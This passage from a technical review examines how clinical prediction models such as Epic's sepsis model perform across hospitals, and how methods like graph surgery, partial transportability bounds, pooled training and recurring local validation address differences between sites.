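Patients' other illnesses probably mattered as well. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, which covered nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and having several conditions were more common. If sepsis causes the abnormal readings and only its frequency differs between hospitals, AUROC should stay the same. A more likely explanation, which the researchers also suggest, is that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other illness in very sick patients. The evidence is thin, though,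 because the correlation between sepsis rate and AUROC across the nine hospitals is −0.80 but shrinks to about −0.2 without the two hospitals where 12% of patients had sepsis.

### Version 2, tuned to each hospital

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which combines many decision trees. Epic trained it using the Sepsis-3 clinical definition, which requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points on a scale of organ failure. Hospitals can also fine-tune its parameters to fit their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

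*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 of the Epic model on 227,091 emergency department visits and hospital stays in four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it first. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92.

| Measure | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
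| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| AUROC per encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that threshold | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| AUROC per prediction, 4-hour horizon | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
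| Evaluations per true case, 4-hour horizon | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |

These AUROCs are not directly comparable with the pooled 0.65 for version 1, because the new study used a different definition of sepsis and included people who went home from the emergency department. When Wong and colleagues ran version 1 silently on the same encounters, it scored between 0.65 and 0.84.

Including patients who go home from the emergency department can make the model's AUROC much higher. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained version 2 of the Epic model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. Its AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two thirds of the encounters ended with the patient going home from the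 emergency department. Hardly any of those patients had sepsis, so the model could easily rank most of them low.

Version 2 seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any system. Using the Sepsis-3 definition, Dutta and colleagues found no fall when they counted only scores from before antibiotics or blood cultures, but AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the lactate order.

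### One threshold, four hospitals

At Michigan, 60% of sepsis patients reached a score of 14 before onset, while at Emory 60% reached 37. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for initial evaluations. A national threshold of 25 would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three systems. A threshold of 37 would catch 60% at Emory and fewer everywhere else.

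The scores are not probabilities, so a score of 37 does not mean a 37% risk. Fine-tuning gives each health system a slightly different model, which can also change what a given score means. Sepsis that starts on a ward, in a patient who is already ill, may raise the score less than sepsis in someone who has just arrived. The frequency of sepsis doesn't explain the pattern. Sepsis was more common at Michigan than at Emory, which on its own should have made Michigan's scores higher, but Michigan's sepsis patients had lower scores.

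A hospital's sepsis rate is also a poor guide to the share of its alerts that are correct. If MetroHealth had only Michigan's results and its own sepsis rate of 1.8%, adjusting for prevalence would lower the estimated positive predictive value from 13% to about 6%. The actual value was 20%. The adjustment moves the estimate in the wrong direction because it assumes that specificity is the same at both hospitals, but it was 83% at Michigan and 96% at MetroHealth.

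These figures all leave out some of the earliest cases. In a patient's first hour, version 2 gives no reliable score without a complete blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a result was available. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. If we count them as missed, sensitivity falls from 60% to about 54% at Emory and 42% at Michigan. Faster lab results could therefore let the alert cover more cases without any change to the model.

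### Scoring encounters or predictions

The AUROCs above 0.80 mostly come from *encounter-level* evaluation, which counts each visit or stay once, usually using the highest score before sepsis began. *Prediction-level* evaluation counts every score separately and checks whether sepsis follows within a set time, such as four hours.

Suppose a patient's score crosses the threshold at 8 a.m. on Monday and stays above it until sepsis begins at 8 a.m. on Wednesday. At the encounter level, this counts as one success. With a score every 15 minutes, the patient has 192 scores above the threshold, but only the last 16 fall within four hours of onset, so the other 176 count as false alarms at the prediction level.

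Evaluating the model at the prediction level with a four-hour horizon lowered the AUROC to between 0.75 and 0.86 in the four health systems. Staff would have to evaluate 24 to 69 scores above the threshold to find one followed by sepsis within four hours. The range was 21 to 35 with a 12-hour horizon and 4 to 8 when the horizon was the rest of the stay. The choice of horizon depends on what staff do with an alert. Four hours suits an alert that calls a doctor to the bedside, while the rest of the stay may suit a list of patients to watch.

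These are counts of scores, not of patients or separate interruptions. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce interruptions, but Wong and colleagues found that most of the remaining alerts would still be false.

Tuttle and colleagues tested version 2 of the model, without local tuning, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, and scored it both per patient and per prediction. The AUROC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction. At a threshold of 25, positive predictive value was 14.5% per patient and about 4% per prediction, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

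They argue that the usual patient-level method overstates a model's performance. For patients with sepsis, their version used the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignored earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis had little time to set off a false alarm, since their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis. Silencing alerts for eight hours reduced the prediction-level AUROC further, to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later, correct alerts.

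The 0.62 isn't directly comparable with the other prediction-level results. Tuttle and colleagues calculated AUROC separately for each hour after admission and then averaged the results, so they compared patients at the same stage of their stay. High scores and sepsis are both concentrated in the first hours, which can raise the AUROC when all hours are combined. They also used a simpler scale of organ failure to define sepsis. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024) report in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* that even small changes to the Sepsis-3 definition can affect performance.

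A better score at either level wouldn't show that alerts help patients. Dutta and colleagues cite only one study in which Epic's model may have improved outcomes. The odds of death from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts, but the study identified sepsis from billing codes. If the alerts led staff to diagnose milder cases, the death rate among recorded cases would have fallen even if no additional patient survived.

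### Where the selection nodes belong

In a selection diagram for the four health systems, case-mix differences would appear as selection nodes pointing to disease and severity. Sepsis was more common at Michigan and Oregon, and more of it began after patients had left the emergency department. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at finding sepsis that begins outside the hospital.

Differences in practice between hospitals would appear as selection nodes pointing to the test and treatment variables. The first-hour blood count is the clearest example, because the share of sepsis cases without one varied threefold. Another example is when doctors order cultures and antibiotics.

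The recorded outcome needs a node even though all four systems used Sepsis-3. Their definition counted an infection only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so untreated sepsis was recorded as no sepsis. Two hospitals with identical patients would record different rates if doctors at one were quicker to order cultures. The alerts were also live during the study and could have prompted some of those orders, although sepsis rates did not change noticeably after version 2 was introduced.

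The effect of the sepsis definition is the easiest to isolate, because researchers can apply several definitions to the same patients. When Dutta and colleagues did this, the model's AUROC was 0.89 with Sepsis-3, 0.94 with a federal rule for reporting hospital quality, and 0.85 with a surveillance definition from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Changing the definition moved the AUROC by as much as 0.09, almost as much as the difference of 0.10 between the best and worst of the four health systems.

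Dutta and colleagues also provide some evidence on case-mix, keeping the model and sepsis definition fixed. Under Sepsis-3, AUROC was 0.88 at academic hospitals, 0.90 at community hospitals and 0.89 at small rural ones. It varied much more with patients' location at the time of prediction. With an eight-hour horizon, it was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The mix of locations may therefore matter more than the type of hospital, though all these hospitals belong to one system and contributed to the same training data.

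The published figures are not enough to separate the effects of case-mix and practice on the differences between the four systems. Michigan and Oregon had more sepsis, later onset, longer stays and more predictions per patient than the other two, so these factors varied together. Each system also used its own tuned version of the model. Because the systems did not share patient records, the methods for dividing a fall in accuracy by cause can't be used.

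### What fine-tuning leaves unknown

A hospital that fine-tunes a model uses its own patients' outcomes, so good results afterwards don't show that the original model transports. Mass General Brigham trained its version on about 250,000 of its own encounters, using Epic's list of inputs, type of model and training settings. It therefore largely reused Epic's method for building a model. This resembles what Pearl and Bareinboim call trivial transportability, in which the result can be estimated from the target's own data.

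Wong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how version 2 would perform without fine-tuning. The untuned model's patient-level AUROC of 0.86 near Boston is within the range of the tuned models, which suggests that it may rank patients about as well, but the hospitals, sepsis definition and scoring window differed. None of these studies ran tuned and untuned models on the same patients, which would show how much fine-tuning adds. The answer matters most to small hospitals, because Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for local tuning.

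### Epic's other models

Patel and colleagues also compared Epic's own figures with outside tests for models that predict deterioration (transfer to intensive care or death), unplanned readmission, and death within about a year.

| Model | Epic's AUROC | Pooled AUROC in outside tests | Range across sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.72 |
| Deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.85 |
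| Readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.82 |

The deterioration model's average almost matches Epic's figure, but its results vary more between sites than the sepsis model's. Even an accurate average can therefore be a poor guide to how the model will perform at one hospital. The lowest result came from a group of 500 COVID-19 patients.

Patel and colleagues conclude that the readmission and end-of-life models, like the sepsis model, performed worse than Epic's figures. The readmission model's shortfall is small, and the two confidence intervals meet at 0.73. That model scored 0.69 at a Swiss hospital, close to the American average. Its lowest score, 0.51, was for patients receiving intravenous antibiotics at home.

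The larger gap for the end-of-life model is probably due in good part to differences in the patients studied. Two of the three studies included only cancer patients, and the third, of adults aged 65 or older, found the highest AUROC, 0.82. At a threshold of 45, the model had a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 70% among patients with metastatic cancer, compared with 23% and 98% among the older adults. A clinic that adopted this threshold because it identified most deaths among cancer patients would miss about three quarters of deaths in a general older population.

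## Training models to carry over, and bounding their error when nothing guarantees it

Hospitals tune Epic's second sepsis model on their own past patients, but small hospitals may not have enough of them. Developers can instead try to train a model that works elsewhere without refitting. Some use a selection diagram to decide what the model may learn from. Others train on records from many hospitals so that no single hospital's practices dominate.

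### Removing what varies between hospitals

*Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) explains the first approach with a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking causes cancer. It also causes heart disease, so doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers, but the data don't record who smokes. Prescribing habits differ between hospitals, so the diagram has an S node pointing at aspirin.

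In an ordinary model, taking aspirin raises a patient's predicted risk of cancer, because people who take it tend to smoke. This prediction works only where doctors prescribe aspirin as they do in the source. Dropping aspirin from the inputs doesn't solve the problem, because aspirin affects pain, the other input, so the relation between pain and cancer also depends on who gets aspirin. In the diagram, holding either input fixed opens the path cancer ← smoking → aspirin ← S. A developer who can only choose which inputs to keep (Subbaswamy and colleagues call this *graph pruning*) has to drop both and give every patient the same risk.

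The *graph surgery estimator* keeps both inputs but uses aspirin only for its effect on pain. It predicts the risk of cancer as if aspirin had been assigned from outside:

P(t | c, do(a)) = P(t) P(c | t, a) / Σ_t′ P(t′) P(c | t′, a)

Here, t is whether the patient has cancer, c is chest pain and a is aspirin. Neither P(t) nor P(c | t, a) depends on prescribing habits, so developers can estimate both in the source setting.

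Suppose half the patients at a lung clinic smoke. Cancer affects 50% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers, so 30% of patients have it overall. Without aspirin, 80% of patients with cancer and 20% of the others have chest pain, and aspirin halves both rates. Doctors in the source give aspirin to 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers, while doctors in the target give it to 10% of smokers and 90% of non-smokers. For a patient with pain and no aspirin, the graph surgery estimator predicts a cancer risk of 0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63%.

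| Patient | Model with every input (correct in the source) | Surgery | True risk in the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aspirin, pain | 77% | 63% | 39% |
| Aspirin, no pain | 36% | 22% | 10% |
| No aspirin, pain | 39% | 63% | 77% |
| No aspirin, no pain | 4% | 10% | 18% |

The model with every input has a Brier score of 0.156 in the source and 0.214 in the target, which is slightly worse than the 0.210 from giving everyone a risk of 30%. Surgery scores 0.175 in the source and 0.152 in the target. Using the stable model therefore raises the Brier score by 0.019 in the source and lowers it by 0.062 in the target.

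The gain depends on how much prescribing changes. Suppose the share of smokers on aspirin and the share of non-smokers on aspirin always add up to 100%. The model with every input then still performs better as long as doctors in the target setting give aspirin to more than about 71% of smokers.

Surgery's predictions are stable across hospitals, but its error can change. The predictions are exactly right only at a hospital where aspirin prescribing doesn't depend on smoking. The error is lower in the target than in the source because fewer of the target's cancer patients take aspirin, so more of their cancers can be detected from pain.

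In a larger diagram, the procedure has four steps:

1. Mark every variable whose mechanism may differ between hospitals with an S node.
2. For every subset of the other inputs, check whether the source data determine the risk given that subset, with the marked variables set from outside. Hidden common causes can make this impossible.
3. Fit each formula that passes the check, using any statistical method.
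4. Keep the one with the lowest error on held-out source data.

Subbaswamy and colleagues proved that if the procedure finds no stable surgery model, none exists. Unlike reweighting, the procedure needs no data from the target setting. But the number of subsets to search doubles with each added input, so 30 inputs give more than a billion subsets, and hospital models often have more than 30 inputs.

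Surgery also works when the S node points at the outcome, a case in which pruning always fails. If cancer arises differently in each hospital, surgery uses only P(c | t, a). This in effect assumes a cancer rate of 50%, so a hospital would have to put in its own rate before reading the results as risks.

### Stable inputs need not be causes

Some researchers recommend using only causes of the outcome as inputs, to keep a model's predicted risks stable. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) shows in a simulated example that this can reduce accuracy unnecessarily. The example compares three rules for predicting a yes-or-no outcome at two sources and a target.

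| Inputs | Error at the two sources | Error in the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten causes and one unstable variable | 1% and 4% | 49% |
| The ten causes only | 20% and 20% | 20% |
| One consequence of the outcome | 3% and 5% | 4% |

The consequence predicts well because the way it arises hardly changes between sites. A developer who compared only errors on the source data would choose the first rule, and one who allowed only causes as predictors would choose the second.

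Some methods look for stable inputs without a diagram, by testing which relations stay the same across several source hospitals. They can only detect differences that occur among those hospitals. If every source hospital prescribes aspirin the same way, aspirin's relation to cancer will look stable. A doctor who knows that prescribing varies elsewhere could still add the S node to a diagram.

### Training on many hospitals

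Ploddi and colleagues searched for methods of developing clinical prediction models that carry over to new settings. They included 18 of the 1,761 articles they found up to August 2023. They divide the methods into knowledge-driven ones, such as graph surgery, and data-driven ones, several of which rely on varied training data.

Pooling is the simplest of these. Developers train one model on the combined records of several hospitals, hoping to dilute patterns peculiar to any one hospital. This can backfire if the hospitals have very different rates of disease and the inputs reveal which hospital a patient is in, as happened with the pneumonia network trained on chest X-rays.

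*Internal-external cross-validation* tests during development whether a model carries over to new sites. Developers train on all hospitals but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until each hospital has been left out once. De Jong and colleagues used the results to choose inputs, penalising models whose performance varied between sites. According to Ploddi and colleagues, this led to more stable models in case studies, but calibration and discrimination still varied across populations.

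An *ensemble* combines the predictions of separate models, each trained on one dataset, so patient records can stay where they are. Ploddi and colleagues describe one that Reps and colleagues built from five American healthcare databases and tested by leaving out each database in turn. It ranked patients in the left-out database better, but its predicted risks were poorly calibrated. This is plausible if the outcome is more common in some databases than in others, because averaging the models' predictions also averages their baseline risks. That average may be wrong for the new population even if the ranking is good.

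*Worst-group training* minimises the error at whichever hospital has the highest error. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all patients, so large hospitals count for more than small ones. Worst-group training therefore protects small or unusual hospitals in the training data, but it gives no guarantee for a hospital that differs from all those in the data. It can also give too much weight to a hospital whose outcomes are simply harder to predict.

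### Antibiotic resistance at four hospitals

Doctors often have to choose an antibiotic one to three days before laboratory results show which drugs will work. *ARMD-Predict* (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) trained models to predict those results from patients' records, using 7.5 million laboratory results from four academic medical centres in California, North Carolina, Texas and Massachusetts. It compared training at one hospital with training on pooled data and with worst-group training.

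Models trained only on Stanford data lost accuracy at other hospitals, by varying amounts. The largest reported drop was for vancomycin in urine samples from hospital patients, where the AUROC fell from 0.838 at Stanford to 0.738 in North Carolina. Models trained on data from all four hospitals had a median AUROC of 0.765 for urine samples from hospital patients, across seven antibiotics and the four sites. Adding the patient's hospital as an input changed this median by less than 0.001.

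These figures don't show how much pooling helped, because the researchers tested the models on different sets of patients. At the Massachusetts hospital, for example, they tested the Stanford models on all patients but the pooled models only on a held-out portion. The median test contained 18,869 cultures for the Stanford models and 3,729 for the pooled models. The pooled models had also trained on other patients from every hospital where the researchers tested them, so their results apply only to hospitals already in the training data.

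The comparison between pooling and worst-group training is fairer, because both used the same test records. At the Massachusetts hospital, worst-group training had a median AUROC of 0.711 and pooling had 0.720. But the training data again included that hospital. The researchers did not repeat worst-group training with a hospital left out, the case where it might be expected to help.

They did leave out each hospital in turn to test a Bayes' rule adjustment for local resistance rates. In the five tests where the new hospital's rate differed from the training rate by at least 3 percentage points, the adjustment reduced the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies from 6.1 to 3.7 points. This suggests that a simple local correction can complement pooling. The test favored the adjustment, though, because it used the hospital's actual resistance rate over the test period, and a hospital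 would normally have only an earlier estimate.

All the main results may overstate performance on future patients. When the researchers trained on earlier records and tested on later ones, AUROC was about 0.04 lower than when both came from the same period.

### Bounding the error in the target

If the selection diagram and source data don't determine a model's error in the target, they may still limit it. Jalaldoust and colleagues call finding such limits *partial transportability*. Their method takes a model, a selection diagram and data from one or more sources, and returns the highest average error the model could have in any target consistent with the data and diagram.

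For variables with only a few possible values, the calculation replaces each equation with a random choice from a finite list of rules. If a yes-or-no symptom depends only on a yes-or-no disease, there are four possible rules: the symptom always occurs, never occurs, occurs only with the disease, or occurs only without it. The probabilities of the rules are unknown, but they must reproduce the source data, and a mechanism with no S node must have the same probabilities in the source and the target. Within these constraints, the method searches for the probabilities that maximize the target error. Jalaldoust and colleagues proved that this maximum is tight, meaning that the same assumptions can't guarantee a lower error.

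The lung clinic is simple enough to solve by hand. The cancer rate stays at 30%, and pain depends on cancer and aspirin as it does in the source. Only two numbers can vary in the target: the share of cancer patients who take aspirin, a, and the share of other patients who do, b. For the model with every input, the average squared error is:

0.3 × [0.265a + 0.478(1 − a)] + 0.7 × [0.178b + 0.032(1 − b)]

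The four decimals in the brackets are the model's average errors for patients with and without cancer, on and off aspirin. The total is highest when a is 0 and b is 1, so that everyone takes aspirin except the patients with cancer. Doing the same for the other models gives:

| Model | Source | Target | Worst possible target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every input | 0.156 | 0.214 | 0.268 |
| Surgery | 0.175 | 0.152 | 0.186 |
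| 30% risk for everyone | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

A hospital that accepts the diagram can be sure that the surgery model will predict better there than assigning every patient the same risk. It has no such assurance about the model that uses every input, even though that model performs best of the three in the source setting.

The bound of 0.268 is pessimistic because the diagram allows the unrecorded common cause to predict cancer perfectly. If researchers had recorded smoking in the source and knew that it was the only common cause, the worst target would be one where every non-smoker takes aspirin and no smoker does, and the bound would fall to 0.221. This method covers every difference the diagram permits, however unlikely, whereas in the sensitivity analysis for unknown outcomes, researchers decide how large a difference to consider.

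### When a bound doesn't help

A bound on a model's error can't justify using the model unless the bound is lower than the error of a rule that ignores the inputs. Jalaldoust and colleagues found bounds that failed this test when they simulated predicting Alzheimer's disease at a hospital with no data. The mechanism behind blood pressure could differ at that hospital, and unrecorded factors such as diet affected both blood pressure and the disease. The bounds for models that used blood pressure were at the level of chance, and only a model that used a symptom of the disease had a better bound.

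Bounds are also likely to be wide if an S node points at the outcome and the inputs are its causes, because the target's outcomes could then follow any pattern. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) shows that source data don't help in this case and the error falls only with more labelled records from the target. If the outcome's mechanism is shared, a large source dataset may be enough on its own.

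Bounds on the effects of actions can also be too wide to rule anything out. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) calls the probability of an outcome after an action partially transportable only if its bounds exclude some values between 0 and 1. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) calculates such bounds piece by piece, and can use an experiment from a different source for each piece.

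For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues represent the mechanisms with neural networks and search for the worst case step by step. If the search stops too early, the error it finds is too low and is no longer a guaranteed bound.

This seems to have happened in one of their examples, which has a yes-or-no input X, a yes-or-no outcome Y and a hidden common cause. According to the search, always predicting the opposite of X would be wrong at most 18% of the time. But the hidden cause could account for the whole association between X and Y in the source, and if it does, the association can reverse when X arises differently. The constraints they list allow a target where this prediction is wrong 91% of the time.

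Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge that needing a diagram restricts their method to a narrow class of problems. Such a diagram is hard to draw for the pixels of an X-ray or the words of a doctor's note.

### Have causal methods beaten pooling?

Causal methods clearly do better in simulations where the diagram is correct by design and the target differs greatly from the sources. Subbaswamy and colleagues simulated the aspirin example with ten training sites that differed in how strongly smoking affected aspirin use. Ordinary regression on the pooled data was most accurate at targets similar to those sites. As targets became less similar, its error grew quickly, while the error of the surgery method hardly changed.

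Jalaldoust and colleagues tested image classifiers that had to tell whether a handwritten digit was five or higher. The digits' colours matched the answer 90% of the time at one source and 80% at the other, but could follow any pattern in the target. The worst-case error was about 95% for ordinary training on pooled data and 90% for worst-group training. It was 65% for a method that looks for relations shared by both sources. Guessing would have given 50%. The team's own method, which repeatedly finds the worst target and retrains the model on it, reached 25%.

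The paper acknowledges that the comparison isn't direct, because only its own method had the diagram. The method's advantage came largely from knowing that colour was unreliable. Anyone who knew this could also have removed the colour, and a classifier trained on grey images had the same worst-case error of 25%.

A fairer test uses real data and a diagram that may be wrong. Subbaswamy and colleagues predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, using two years of records and a diagram they had to guess. Within each year, they tested on each season in turn after training on the other three, which gave eight tests. They also tested anchor regression, which assumes that differences between settings have a limited size.

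| Method | Average error over eight tests | Highest error in any test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anchor regression | 33.5 | 46.7 |
| Pooled regression | 33.9 | 47.7 |
| Graph surgery | 34.7 | 54.8 |
| Graph pruning | 38.3 | 48.2 |

Surgery had the lowest error in three tests, but on average it did slightly worse than pooling. Its highest error was also the highest of any method, a poor result for a technique meant to protect against bad cases. Ploddi and colleagues write that surgery consistently outperformed ordinary regression when the seasons differed most. That claim is too strong, because surgery did worst, with an error of 54.8, in the season where pooled regression had its highest error, 47.7.

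Fehr and colleagues' simulation of cognitive impairment also favoured keeping every input over using only causes, at least for ranking patients.

These results are compatible, because the advantage of causal methods depends on how much the target differs from the sources. Pooling is a reasonable default for a hospital that differs from the training hospitals about as much as they differ from each other. Surgery is more attractive when developers know that a particular mechanism, such as a prescribing policy, could change much more than it has so far, and can measure what they need to remove its influence.

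Neither the bicycle data nor the simulations show how often hospitals are in the second position. Ploddi and colleagues think the most important task for future research is to compare the methods on simulated and real data. In a fair comparison, researchers would draw the diagram before seeing the test hospital's data, leave that hospital out of training entirely, and score every method on the same patients.

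## Testing a model on a hospital's own patients

A hospital can test any model on its own patients before relying on it. Some researchers think these local tests should replace *external validation*, the usual practice of testing a finished model on patients from one or a few other places.

### Why one good result proves little

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that a good result elsewhere never justifies calling a model "validated". Patients and measurements differ between places and change over time, so a study at one hospital in one year measures the model's performance only in that place and period.

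One of their examples is a model that predicts death in hospital from COVID-19, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its AUROC averaged 0.77, but at a new site it could range from 0.63 to 0.87. Calibration varied even more. On average, the number of deaths was 0.65 times the number predicted, and at a new site that ratio could range from 0.23 to 1.89.

Another example is a neural network for detecting hip fractures on X-rays, which had an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were alike in age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUROC dropped to 0.67. When they also matched patients on the scanner and the urgency of the X-ray order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than chance.

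EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated deaths in Britain and Ireland as it aged. In 2001, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By 2011, it predicted 7.6%, and only 2.8% died. Its AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no clear decline, so a hospital that checked only AUROC would have missed the problem.

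Van Calster and colleagues want more external validation. They recommend testing promising models at many sites to learn how much performance varies, then testing the chosen model locally before use and monitoring it afterwards. They also reject the practice of declaring a model validated because its AUROC exceeds a threshold such as 0.7.

### The proposal to test at every site

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that each hospital should test a model before using it and keep repeating the test. The idea comes from commercial software, where engineers routinely monitor and update models in use.

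Youssef and colleagues argue that researchers tend to choose datasets for external validation because they are available, not because they represent the places that will use the model. Companies then sell the model to hospitals of every kind. Many models also use what the group calls operational inputs, which describe how a hospital delivers care. The group would be suspicious of a readmission model that worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, given how much patients, care and record-keeping differ. In a selection diagram, each operational input would probably have its own S node.

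*All models are local* (2023), a longer version of the article, says that external validation "may not even be necessary". Youssef and colleagues also consider whether a hospital without data could rely on tests from a similar population, but they object that nobody has a validated measure of how similar two populations are, and that hospitals with similar patients can still differ in equipment and workflow.

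A hospital needs figures from its own patients, but external validation should be kept as well, because a hospital needs outside evidence to decide which models to test. Suppose five models each catch 60% of cases, and a hospital tries all of them on the same 100 cases. If the models miss largely different patients, the best of the five results will be about 65% on average, just by chance. Results from many other sites would show that the top-scoring model is no better than the rest.

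A local test also provides little evidence about whether the model will work elsewhere, which matters to developers, regulators and other hospitals considering it. Researchers learned how much the accuracy of Epic's sepsis model varies between hospitals only because they tested it at many of them and published the results.

Small hospitals have the most to gain from outside evidence, because they see few cases and may have nobody to run the tests. Suppose a model catches 60% of cases on average across many hospitals, with a standard deviation between hospitals of 8 percentage points. A small hospital tests it on 50 cases and finds that it catches 72%, with a margin of error of 12 points. If the hospital has no reason to think it is unusual, it can average the two figures, weighting each by its precision, which gives an estimate of 67% with a margin of error of 10 points.

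### From old records to daily use

A hospital usually begins a local test by running the model on past records of patients whose outcomes it knows, then comparing the predictions with those outcomes. This is quick, but it can give the model information that would not have been available at the time of the prediction. For example, a record may list a blood result under the time a nurse drew the blood, although the laboratory reported it an hour later.

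The next step is *silent running*, in which the model scores current patients but staff don't see the scores. This tests the model on data as they arrive. It also leaves care unchanged, so the model can't influence the outcomes used to judge it. A hospital without usable past records can start here. Youssef and colleagues cite a study in which researchers adapted a general deterioration model to COVID-19 patients using data from the first few weeks of the pandemic.

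The hospital then chooses the score that will trigger an alert, since a threshold that suits one hospital may not suit another. Suppose a hospital has 20,500 encounters a year, 369 of them with sepsis.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases caught per year | False alarms per year | Alerts per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher | 60% | 96% | 221 | 805 | 2.8 |
| Lower | 75% | 90% | 277 | 2,013 | 6.3 |

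The lower threshold catches about 55 more cases and adds about 1,200 false alarms, or 22 for each extra case. That may be acceptable if a nurse only has to glance at a chart after each alert, but not if a doctor has to come to the bedside.

If the predicted risks are inaccurate, the hospital can recalibrate or fine-tune the model, preferably after looking for the reason. It should then test the adjusted model and the chosen threshold on later patients, because a threshold or adjustment that looks best on one set of patients does so partly by chance.

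Marcus Schabacker, who heads the medical device safety nonprofit ECRI, thinks hospitals should decide who has authority over an AI tool before they introduce it (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). Somebody has to be able to override the tool, suspend it across a unit and decide when it is safe to use again. Schabacker also doubts that requiring a clinician to review the output offers much protection unless the hospital checks how often reviewers catch serious errors.

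After that, the hospital repeats its checks. It can compare recent inputs and scores with earlier ones every week, because this requires no outcomes. Checking accuracy takes much longer. To detect a fall in sensitivity from 60% to 50% between two periods, with the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, a hospital needs about 390 sepsis cases in each period. If 1.8% of its patients have sepsis, collecting that many takes more than 21,000 encounters per period.

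### How many patients a test needs

The number of true cases needed to estimate a sensitivity p to within a margin of error d, with 95% confidence, is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For a sensitivity of 0.60 and a margin of 0.05, this gives 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.0025 = 369 cases. The number of encounters needed to find that many cases depends on how common the disease is. In the four health systems that tested Epic's second sepsis model, 1.8% to 6.4% of encounters involved sepsis.

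| Margin of error | True cases | Encounters at 1.8% | Encounters at 6.4% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | 93 | 5,200 | 1,450 |
| 5 points | 369 | 20,500 | 5,800 |
| 3 points | 1,025 | 56,900 | 16,000 |

Van Calster and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that an external validation needs at least 100 to 200 cases, or the same number of non-cases if those are rarer. With that many cases, a sensitivity of 60% has a margin of error of 7 to 10 percentage points.

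A hospital with 2,000 encounters a year and a sepsis rate of 1.8% has about 36 sepsis cases a year. Collecting 369 would take about ten years, and by then the model, the patients and the treatments would all have changed. After one year, the margin of error on sensitivity would be 16 percentage points, so a measured sensitivity of 60% would be compatible with a true value between 44% and 76%.

The same hospital could measure false alarms quite well. It sees 1,964 patients without sepsis in a year, enough to estimate a specificity of 96% to within 1 point. If the alert's sensitivity were 60%, it would flag about 100 patients, enough to estimate the positive predictive value to within 8 points. A small hospital can therefore find out in a year whether an alert will waste its staff's time, but it needs evidence from larger hospitals on how many cases the alert will miss.

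### Deciding what to measure first

A selection diagram can help a hospital with few cases decide what to measure. The hospital lists the S nodes it can't rule out, estimates how much each difference could change the figure it cares about, and starts with those that could change it most and are easiest to check.

Suppose the hospital wants to know what share of its alerts would be correct if it used the disease test with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%. It thinks about 2% of its patients have the disease, but the rate could be as high as the source's 7%. Because of the spectrum effect, it is also unsure about the test's specificity and how much a smaller share of severe cases would matter. The table changes one of these at a time and keeps the disease rate at 2% in the last two rows.

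| What may differ | Plausible range | Share of alerts that are correct | What the hospital must record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
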